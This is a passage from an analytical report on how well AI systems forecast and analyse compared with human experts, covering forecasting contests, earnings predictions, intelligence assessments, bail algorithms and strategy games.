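Good Judgment objects not only to the lack of teamwork but also that the superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts in 2024. ForecastBench takes only one forecast per platform question from any entrant, so people and AI systems were on equal terms on updating. The complaint about teamwork is stronger. The human median benefits from averaging about eight people's forecasts, but not from those people pointing out each other's mistakes. The supervisor agent in Bridgewater's system does roughly that job. Good Judgment expects a new round under the same conditions to repeat the problem. It would prefer an ongoing competition in which people and AI systems both update their forecasts, on questions that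 public and private decision makers have nominated.

Its complaint about the choice of questions has support from outside the company. Alur and colleagues, who do not sell human forecasts, point out that ForecastBench includes questions about chess ratings and that Metaculus has asked its bots about podcast rankings. They chose 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and AI, leaving out those with little trading, and asked about each at five dates, which made 1,610 questions. These are closer to the questions that governments and companies ask. Their system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but on this set it did worse than the market price, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better). No superforecasters answered these questions, so the result does not show whether people would have done better.

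### Copying market prices

For every platform question, ForecastBench gives all forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system could do fairly well just by repeating that price. Good Judgment cites the Institute's earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with the prices in its prompt. It complains that the July announcement did not examine whether the leading systems do the same.

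Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying alone and called it the copier line. In August 2026 it was 70.9 on the Brier Index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Copying the more recent price from the day the forecasts were due would have scored 72.3, so copying alone cannot explain Cassi's result. It might explain many of the others, because 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than the copier line.

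Dominus compared 527 entries with the fresher price. None was significantly better after correction, and 442 were significantly worse. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always going to be the benchmark, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute had singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

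Good forecasters often agree with good markets, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. Human forecasters also used the prices, and one superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

A system's performance without a market price matters more to an organisation, because no market covers questions such as whether its main supplier will miss a delivery. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Systems that do their own research depend on the price much less. Alur and colleagues tested this on 76 platform questions, blocking the main prediction-market sites so that the system could not look up the price.

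| What produced the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.116 |
| Model with the market price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with its own searches | 0.085 |
| Model with its own searches and the price | 0.075 |

The model was more accurate when it used its own research than when it used the market price, and more accurate than the price itself. This was a back-test on few questions, so the exact figures are not very reliable. On the larger set of traded markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. The system must therefore have picked up some information that traders had missed or underweighted.

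The *Financial Times* published a less favourable result in July 2026, which Good Judgment summarises. The newspaper back-tested forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, comparing an AI system, the market and superforecasters. The AI was about as accurate as the market, and its written reasoning showed why, since the explanation for one meeting included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet judge where the market was wrong.

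Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions. In September 2025, for example, they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's was at first below 90%. The Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year, so the test can have covered only about a dozen decisions. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' squared error was only 0.0064 lower than the market's. Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market trackers must move whenever the market moves. Bridgewater's results show that this is not true of every system, though it may be true of the one the newspaper tested.

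Betting profits would also be evidence that AI forecasters do not simply copy market prices, because nobody can make money by agreeing with the price. FutureSearch let its AI bet where its forecasts differed from the market's, and its $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi grew by 6% between June and September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. One of the developers behind Preseen, another startup, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Both figures are hard to interpret, since traders who lost money have less reason to publicise their results.

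### The matches between Pros and bots

The Metaculus matches do not rely on an old human baseline, because the ten Pros answer new questions each season. A typical question from spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. In the table, negative scores mean that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
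| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0, worked out from the p-value |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December, reports that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 99.7% of the probability that the Pros gave it.

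The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal. A gap of 0.26 points with a two-sided p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The 90% interval therefore runs from about −5.5 to 5.0, just outside the 5-point margin that the spring result met, so either side could still have a modest lead. The p-value for the change in the bots' performance between spring and summer was 0.784, so we cannot conclude that they improved.

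Bots have improved since 2025, when the Pros' lead was large and statistically significant. There is no score for autumn 2025, so the table does not show when the gap closed. Newer models are a likely cause. In a survey after the spring season, the ten highest-placed developers who responded all reported using GPT-5.2 or later, and nine of them reported using GPT-5.4. Metaculus found that using GPT-5.4 was the best single predictor of a bot's performance, although the link was not statistically significant.

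These results apply only to a team of the best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots that entered in summer, they scored −12.08 against the Pros. Individual Pros also kept an advantage. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its Pros by the middle of 2027, and the two matches since then are no reason to expect it later.

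When accuracy is this close, an organisation may choose between them on cost. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Why an AI won the Metaculus Cup

In the same summer that the Pros finished level or slightly ahead, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest, open to anyone, with $5,000 in prizes. When the summer edition ended on 5 September 2026, AI systems placed first, second and fifth, and people placed third and fourth. One man in Texas, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning bot, and he estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

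The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily among the world's best forecasters, whereas Metaculus chooses its Pros for their track records. Many entrants also answer only some of the questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, only 54 of 1,130 people forecast on more than three-quarters of them, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd, in the top 3% overall, but everyone who finished above it was one of those 54 regulars, so more than half of the regulars beat it.

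The Cup's scoring also helps bots, because it awards the most points to those who are closest to the right answer for longest. If important news breaks on the second day of a month-long question, a bot that checks every hour will update that day, but a person who logs in once a week may hold an outdated forecast for several days. In the matches, this delay would not lower the Pros' scores, because they have three days for each question and only the last forecast they make before it closes counts.

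The Cup also has an individual winner, who probably had some luck given the number of entrants. The matches compare teams, and the Pros can learn from each other. These differences all push the results in the same direction, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes Cup results as closer to exhibition games than to strict head-to-head contests. The article attributes the bots' success mainly to how much research they can do. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. An AI can do in half an hour what would take the author a week. The article also lists the agents' weaknesses: they cannot open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply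 probability, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

The Cup is a good guide for an organisation that wants someone to watch hundreds of questions continuously, because it rewards that kind of work. The matches are a better guide if the organisation needs a single careful forecast by a fixed date.

### Long horizons, new events and conditional questions

None of these contests tests forecasts over several years. The Cup lasts about four months, and the questions in the spring 2026 match resolved by May. AI systems will also answer longer-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post, describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes the system answered 7%, citing among other things the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the likely low take-up of preventive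 treatments for a mild illness. The reasoning is sensible, but nobody can score the forecast until 2040.

People's forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look, though good forecasters' accuracy falls less. The Hindustan Times cites research by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better than AI at forecasting years ahead. His view carries some weight because it goes against his employer's interest, but capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test it properly.

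Metaculus will host a somewhat longer test starting in early 2027, a year-long contest that AI agents may enter, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026). It will have only about 35 questions, far too few to detect a small gap between AI and human forecasters.

The evidence on unprecedented events is also thin. The Institute treats platform questions as a test of judgement about unprecedented events, but Dominus found that the market price for half of these questions was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, meaning most traders already considered them nearly settled. A good average score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a system can cope with a new kind of crisis.

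Good forecasters normally start from a base rate and adjust it a little for current circumstances, but this approach has failed for AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. The post counts this as another miss.

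Some experts see no flaw in the method. They argue that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a long list of misses may be a single mistake repeated, and even a good forecaster makes some mistakes. But a company that had used the forecasts to plan its investments would have seen all its plans go wrong together. People at the Institute say that telling a system to assume rapid AI progress does not help, because the system just raises its estimates for every AI question without working out the consequences.

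Many decisions depend on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a government may want to know how likely a recession is if it raises taxes. Roughly a year before the November post, the Institute tested AI systems on such questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts quoted in the post thought that AI systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters. Cassi disagrees. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that the company is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. Those sales show that there is demand for the forecasts, but not that they are accurate. The Institute is working on a benchmark that should provide a better measure of accuracy.

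Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a decision maker what an action would cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is already weak before an election. If it is weak, the opposition wins 80% of the time, and the following year is bad with a probability of 60% whoever wins. If it is strong, the opposition wins 20% of the time, and the following year is bad with a probability of 10%. The chance of a bad year given an opposition victory is then

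(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 50%.

The same calculation produces 20% given a government victory. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but the election has no effect on the economy in this example, so a voter who chose the government to avoid a bad year would have misread the forecasts.

An AI system could try to solve this by forecasting separately for weak and strong economies, and for many other circumstances at once. Ten yes/no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a team of people but manageable for software. At least one company does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. In the real world, researchers cannot observe what would have happened under the other choice, so the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change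 one decision and play on many times, then compare the AI's forecasts with what the change caused. Real countries are harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment could at least show how much accuracy a system loses when it predicts the effects of a choice rather than events.

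## Analysis in finance, intelligence and the courts

Professional analysts usually deliver more than a prediction. A bank's report on a carmaker may forecast next year's profit, explain why margins are falling, and leave out a lawsuit that the analyst considers minor. Anyone can score the profit forecast when the company publishes its accounts, but no later event settles whether the explanation was good, whether the analyst asked the right question, or whether the lawsuit belonged in the report. Most comparisons between professionals and machines therefore score only the predictions.

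### Earnings forecasts

Company earnings suit such tests because listed companies must report them and brokerage analysts publish forecasts of them. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether a company's earnings per share would rise or fall the following year. They gave the model only two years of balance sheets and three years of income statements, in a standard format with no names or dates. In the more detailed of two prompts, they told it to note important changes, calculate and interpret financial ratios, and only then make a prediction.

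Kim and colleagues used the median of at least three analysts' forecasts as the human prediction. If the median was above the current year's earnings, they counted this as a prediction that earnings would rise. The comparison covered 39,533 company-years between 1983 and 2021.

| Forecaster | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Assuming last year's direction continues | 49.11% |
| Analysts, within a month of the accounts | 52.71% |
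| Analysts, four to six months after the accounts | 56.58% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.33% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 60.35% |

GPT-4 with the detailed prompt beat even the later forecasts, which analysts made after seeing one or two more quarterly reports. However, the table doesn't include a baseline that predicts a rise every time. Earnings rose in about 55.5% of the study's full sample, and about as often in the part with analyst forecasts, so that baseline would have beaten the analysts' early forecasts and finished only about five percentage points behind GPT-4.

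The study's other measure, the F1 score, combines the share of predicted rises that happened with the share of actual rises that the forecaster predicted. GPT-4 scored 63.45% on the full sample. Predicting a rise every time would score 71% (2 × 0.555 / (0.555 + 1)), so a high F1 score is not evidence of skill here.

The result did not require a language model either. On the full sample of 150,678 company-years, a small neural network trained each year on the previous five years' accounts was right 60.45% of the time, compared with 60.31% for GPT-4. Unlike GPT-4, however, the network needed thousands of past cases to train on.

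The analysts still had information that GPT-4 lacked. Both were less accurate on small and loss-making companies, but the analysts' accuracy fell less, possibly because they also know about a firm's managers and market. When Kim and colleagues put both predictions into one statistical model, each made the model more accurate. The analysts also may not have been trying to get the direction right. They publish an amount, from which the researchers inferred a direction, and they do not always have an incentive to be accurate.

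### Remembered outcomes

GPT-4's training data ran to April 2023, so the model could have learned how nearly all of these companies fared. Kim and colleagues checked for this by asking it to name the company behind each of 10,000 sets of accounts. It was right 0.07% of the time and kept suggesting the same few famous firms, such as Tesla and Amazon. Its predictions were also much less accurate in 2008–2009 and 2020, when knowledge of the financial crisis or the pandemic would have helped most. This is good evidence against simple recall, although failing to name a company does not prove that memory had no influence on the predictions.

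A more convincing test used earnings for 2023, which companies published after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 was right 58.96% of the time and the neural network 59.10%. The network could not have seen the results in advance, and GPT-4's similar accuracy suggests that it did not need to either.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, also used GPT-4 Turbo but found that analysts forecast earnings much better. They took 7,114 earnings announcements by 1,000 companies, half from the year before the model's training cutoff and half from the year after. The model received the text of each announcement as well as the company's financial statements, and predicted earnings per share a year ahead. As a fraction of the share price, GPT's average error exceeded the analysts' by 0.033 before the cutoff and 0.038 after it, or $1.65 and $1.90 on a $50 share.

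GPT's accuracy varied widely. It was more accurate than the analysts in over a quarter of cases, and its median error was only 0.025, against a mean of 0.076, so a minority of very large errors accounted for much of the mean. Its stated confidence did not systematically fall after the cutoff, so that confidence was little guide to the extra risk.

The two studies' results differ most on the direction of earnings. When Li, Shen and colleagues asked GPT directly whether earnings would rise or fall, it was right 47.7% of the time, while the analysts' forecasts implied the right direction 71.1% of the time. The researchers suggest that they could not reproduce the earlier result because the sample, period and framing of the task differed, and possibly because of leakage in the earlier study. But leakage could have inflated only GPT's score, and the analysts' score differs between the studies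 by 18 points, more than GPT's does. Neither study can therefore be a general measure of how good analysts are.

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, also found that AI models did not consistently beat individual analysts when predicting earnings per share directly. It gave 13 freely downloadable models the management commentary from US companies' quarterly reports, along with company figures and a summary of analysts' expectations. The models' forecasts were slightly more pessimistic than the analysts', falling on average at the 43rd percentile of analysts' forecasts for the same company. The reports date from 2001 to 2024, so the models may have memorised some outcomes, but that would have improved their forecasts. The more serious limitation is that all 13 models were small, and systems several times their size are now in common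 use.

Researchers have developed several ways to deal with leakage in financial tests. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a measure of how much a model could have learned about an outcome in training. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the measure was clearly above zero for every year up to the model's training cutoff in December 2023 and almost zero for the year after. Testing only on events after the cutoff removes the leakage but leaves few events. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on text up to a given year, which would allow tests on much longer periods. Training that many models is expensive, so they are much smaller than commercial ones.

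*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (November 2026) tests AI agents that trade shares after earnings reports and bad news. Each agent makes every decision twice, once with the company's name and once without it, and the researchers compare results before and after the model's training cutoff. They conclude that the agents' only advantage came from what the model had memorized in training. They also cite earlier work in which the profits of AI trading agents vanished after the cutoff. These tests measure trading decisions, not the accuracy of earnings forecasts, but they are a reason to ignore any trading record from before a model's cutoff.

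Kim et al. and Li, Shen et al. both tested a model several generations older than the ones that now match Metaculus's Pro forecasters, so their results are weak evidence about how current systems would compare with analysts.

### Share prices

A machine that learns only from earlier data avoids the problem of memory. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built one to predict share prices from company accounts, regulatory filings and economic statistics. It combined several statistical learning methods and was not a modern language model. For each year's forecasts, they trained it on data from the previous five years. They compared its predictions with analysts' target prices, using a database of almost 700,000 forecasts by about 10,000 analysts.

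The machine's forecast was closer to the actual price than the analyst's in 53.7% of cases between 2001 and 2016. An ordinary linear regression was closer in only 19.3%, so the choice of method mattered far more than the use of a formula. In the published version, which covers 12-month returns up to 2018, the machine was more accurate than the analyst in 54.5% of cases, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). That share fell to 53.5% when the researchers corrected the analysts' forecasts for known biases, such as those caused by their incentives.

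These wins are narrow, and an average of several analysts would have been harder to beat than individual analysts. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the errors. A machine could win slightly more than half of its comparisons by a dollar and lose the rest by ten dollars.

Analysts did better on small companies, companies whose value lay in intangible assets such as research, and companies in distressed industries. The machine did better when there was a lot of public information to process. Its lead shrank over time as analysts gained access to new data, such as satellite images of shops' car parks, and their employers hired AI specialists. A company that relied on the average for the whole period would therefore overestimate the machine's advantage at the end of it.

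When Cao and colleagues added the analysts' forecasts to the machine's inputs, its win rate rose from 53.7% to 57.3%. In the published study, the combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the machine's. As with Wittman's psychiatric scale, the best results came when people supplied some of the information and a formula combined it.

### Intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from memoranda by analysts in Canada's Privy Council Office. In one example Mandel gives in the magazine Policy Options, an analyst thought it very unlikely (counted as a probability of 1 in 10) that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

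The forecasts had very good calibration and discrimination. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The analysts tended to be underconfident, especially on the forecasts that mattered most to policymakers, perhaps because they expected to answer for mistakes. An agency that knows this can correct for it by moving its analysts' probabilities further from 50%, as developers do with AI forecasts.

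This record looks much better than that of the experts in Tetlock's study, but Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against treating the two as directly comparable. Tetlock set the questions his experts answered, whereas an analyst writing a memorandum has some choice over what to predict. Someone who often predicts that stable governments will survive the year can earn a good Brier score with little skill. The Canadian researchers rated the difficulty of each forecast and included the ratings in their dataset, which has been available online since 2026. These ratings help with comparisons between the Canadian analysts, but Tetlock's questions have no matching ratings.

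Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not systematically track their accuracy. Without such records, an agency cannot compare an AI system's accuracy with that of its own analysts.

The Canadian study did not compare analysts with a machine, and its old forecasts would be a poor test of a current language model, whose training data may include the outcomes. A fair comparison would need new questions, and the model would need to read the same secret reports as the analysts. The Metaculus matches and ForecastBench do not provide this comparison, because they use public information and mostly cover events with a clear date and outcome.

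Many assessments, such as those of a reactor closed to inspectors, cannot be compared using outcomes. A successful warning can also look like a mistake. If a government reinforces its border after hearing that an attack is likely, it may deter the attack, and a scorer who looks only at the outcome will then penalise whoever gave the highest probability.

### Expert ratings of reports

When an organisation has no outcomes to check reports against, it can ask experts to rate the reports. US intelligence agencies introduced new standards for analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. *Better Together* tested whether people can apply these standards consistently. Fifteen trained raters used them to judge the reasoning in 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable, but averages across raters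 had good to excellent reliability. The researchers recommend using at least three raters.

Reliability here means the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the reports and not from the raters. If a single rating has a reliability of r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is 0.4, for example, the average rating has a reliability of 0.67 with three raters and 0.91 with fifteen. With a single rater per report, an AI report could score higher than an analyst's only because a more generous reader rated it.

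Even perfect agreement among raters would not show that highly rated reports are more accurate, since the raters might all reward the same irrelevant quality. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the accepted standards of good intelligence analysis come mostly from respected insiders, and that agencies have rarely tested whether following them improves accuracy. They suggest that some standards may make reports worse.

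The earnings study by Wang and colleagues shows how output can look more professional while becoming less accurate. The models either predicted earnings directly or proposed an adjustment to the analysts' average forecast. Adjusting raised the share of forecasts within the range of the analysts' own from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also increased the average error. An expert who judged the forecasts by how reasonable they looked would probably have preferred the less accurate method.

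This risk is greater with language models, which can produce a fluent, well-organised report whether or not its conclusions are right. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) rates investment reports by AI research agents and professional analysts. The professionals' reports were better overall, particularly in depth and coherence of argument, but the best AI agent, Google's Gemini, got the highest mark of all for its treatment of assumptions. The benchmark rightly scores the accuracy of financial forecasts separately, because clearly stated assumptions can still be wrong.

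An organisation can test its own raters in the same way. It could take a hundred old reports containing forecasts that have since resolved, remove the authors' names, and have people who do not know the outcomes rate them. If the rank correlation between the ratings and the forecasts' accuracy is close to zero, the organisation should not use the ratings to decide whether people or AI systems judge better, though they may still show which reports are clear or useful to a minister.

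### Pretrial release

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial according to whether they expect them to return to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared the city's judges with an algorithm trained on past cases. The comparison is difficult because researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released that defendant.

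Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them fail to appear. An algorithm would also release 70, but not exactly the same ones.

| Defendants | Judge | Algorithm | Failures to appear if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | releases | releases | 8 |
| 10 | releases | detains | 6 |
| 10 | detains | releases | unknown |
| 20 | detains | detains | unknown, but not needed |

The algorithm's total would be 8 plus the number of failures to appear among the ten people whom only the judge detained, which the records cannot show. If those ten had behaved like the average released defendant, two would have failed to appear, and the algorithm's total would be 10, compared with the judge's 14. But the judge may have detained them for reasons missing from the file, such as a remark in court about leaving the state. If seven of the ten would have failed to appear, the algorithm's total would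 be 15, one more than the judge's.

Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, of whom 17 fail to appear, and a stricter judge with a similar mix of cases releases 70, of whom 14 fail to appear. Researchers can have the algorithm choose 10 of the lenient judge's 80 to detain. If 7 of those 10 failed to appear, 10 failures remain among the other 70, compared with 14 for the stricter judge at the same release rate. The researchers don't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 80 defendants.

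This method can test only whether an algorithm chooses additional people to detain better than a strict judge does. It provides no information about defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, and it depends on the judges receiving similar cases.

In one of the study's simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. In the study's main results, "crime" includes failure to appear in court. These figures are less certain than a comparison between lenient and strict judges would be, because the simulation uses the records of released defendants to estimate what some similar jailed defendants would have done if released. It also assumes that the algorithm's choices take effect, whereas a real judge may override a risk score.

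Judges may also care about outcomes the algorithm does not predict. A judge who detains a defendant with a violent record but a low risk of missing court may be trying to protect a witness rather than misjudging that risk. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in who was jailed. That makes it less likely that the judges were simply pursuing other goals, but a study can check only the goals that researchers think of and can measure.

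## Strategic choices in business and war games

Strategic business decisions are harder to evaluate than bail decisions. A court that releases thousands of defendants soon learns which of them failed to return, but a company's board may decide only once in ten years whether to enter a new market. The result arrives years later and also reflects the state of the economy, how well the managers carried out the plan, and luck. If the company enters, the board never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed out. Rivals also react, so a price cut that would have worked against a passive competitor may fail against one that matches it.

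Skill is almost impossible to measure from so few decisions. Suppose an executive picks the better of two options 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. At one major decision a year, an observer would need about 190 years of decisions with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Felipe Csaszar, a strategy researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in the debate *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) that AI will learn strategy only if researchers find ways to check strategic judgements against results. The journal issue's introductory essay, which has the same title, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, not where the reasoning is deepest. So far, researchers have mostly tested AI on substitutes for real strategic decisions, such as crowdfunding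 campaigns, business games and simulated wars.

### The venture tournament

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde tested forecasts of which new ventures would raise the most money. The ventures were 30 US technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products, and all had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected all the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still open, and archived them publicly before the results were known.

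The language models and human judges all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by the number of comparisons they won. The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, who each judged three pairs, and combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors, who were MBA students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting, each ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera.

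| Ranking | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 | not reported |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The human range of 0.04 to 0.45 covers only four rankings, because no manager has an individual ranking. Gemini's lead over the managers is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.063). Luck probably helped Gemini's score, since it was the best of 19 models and the test had only 30 projects. The models then ranked a second set of 26 projects, without human competitors. Their correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the best, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

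The conditions did not favour the managers. They received $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and their consent form described the bonus as a reward for agreeing with the crowd rather than for being right. Nobody saw the pictures and page designs that Kickstarter's users saw, and the investors could not question the founders. The tournament therefore tests the ability of people and models to weigh facts but not to find them.

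Csaszar and colleagues also averaged the rankings. Combining Gemini with the best investor gave 0.67, and combining the three best models gave about 0.69, both below Gemini alone. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together reached 0.77, but the improvement was not significant. This is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems, because nobody knew beforehand that Gemini would win. A company that had chosen one of the Claude models, which do well on most general tests, would have had one of the weakest models in the tournament. Averaging several models protects against a bad choice, even if it does not beat the best model. The researchers combined only finished rankings, so their test does not cover people who discuss a case with a model.

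The study has no simple baseline, but one can be calculated from its list of projects. Thirteen of the projects were physical products, and 17 were apps, websites or other software. Ranking every physical product above every piece of software, with ties within each group, produces a correlation of about 0.63. With ties broken at random, this rule orders about 69% of pairs correctly. It would have beaten all three investors, the managers and the average model, though not the best models. The comparison is biased in the rule's favour because the idea for the rule came from the results. Still, much of the models' advantage may have come from knowing that physical products raise more on Kickstarter than software does.

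An investor who can back only five projects cares more about the top of a ranking than about the whole. Csaszar and colleagues therefore calculated how much money each ranking's top five raised, as a share of what the true top five raised. The managers scored 85%, far above the best investor's 50% and about the same as many of the models. However, two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the true top five's money, so a ranking's score depended mostly on whether its top five included them. The managers' top five must have included both, and the best investor's only one.

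Money raised on Kickstarter is also a limited measure of strategic success. It shows what backers would pay for over a few weeks, but not whether the company delivered the product, made a profit or survived competition, or even whether the campaign met its target. HumaneCheck, an app, raised $13,172 of its $25,000 target but ranks above Toolkaiser, which raised $12,869 and needed only $10,000. Csaszar and colleagues accept that Kickstarter leaves out competition between firms, long-run changes in technology and a company's ability to carry out its plans. Their results apply best to similar work, such as an investor's first screening of hundreds of pitches.

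### Two business games

Unlike Kickstarter, a game can include a series of decisions that depend on each other. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 language models play Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching game. The player runs a battery company for up to eight years. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between an established battery, which initially brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new technology. Sales of the established battery fall around the fourth year. The new technology needs several years of investment before it pays off, but can then grow very fast. The player loses the job after three years of losses in a row or badly wrong sales forecasts.

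Advice on how to win the game is public, and four of six models could describe it when asked about the game by name. Allen and McDonald therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six models could give useful advice about the game under its new name.

The score is the average of three results: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from the new technology in the final year. The researchers rescaled each result so that the worst run scores 0 and the best scores 1. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average of 249 MBA students. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more advanced models from mid-2025, scored below the student average, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, from late 2025.

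The more advanced models made good profits from the established battery but neglected the new technology. GPT-5, for instance, proposed pausing all research on it, partly because it would take so long to pay off. When the researchers told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly, and o3-mini spent so much on the technology that it lost the job early. The newer models showed the same weakness in a version of the game in which nobody could lose the job.

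This result depends partly on the choice of score. For example, if one player scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, and another scores 0.6 for each, the second wins by 0.60 to 0.43 with equal weights. An owner who gave profit 70% of the weight and the others 15% each would prefer the first, by 0.69 to 0.60. In the main test, neither the students nor the models were told which outcome to maximise.

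The game also has only one future, in which the new technology can succeed. If the same models had played a version in which it was bound to fail, their caution would have looked wise. The results show that the models played this game badly, but many games with different endings would be needed to show that they are too cautious in general. The students had an advantage because they were taking a course that covered how new technologies displace old ones. They also played unsupervised, and Allen and McDonald treat their scores as context rather than a direct comparison.

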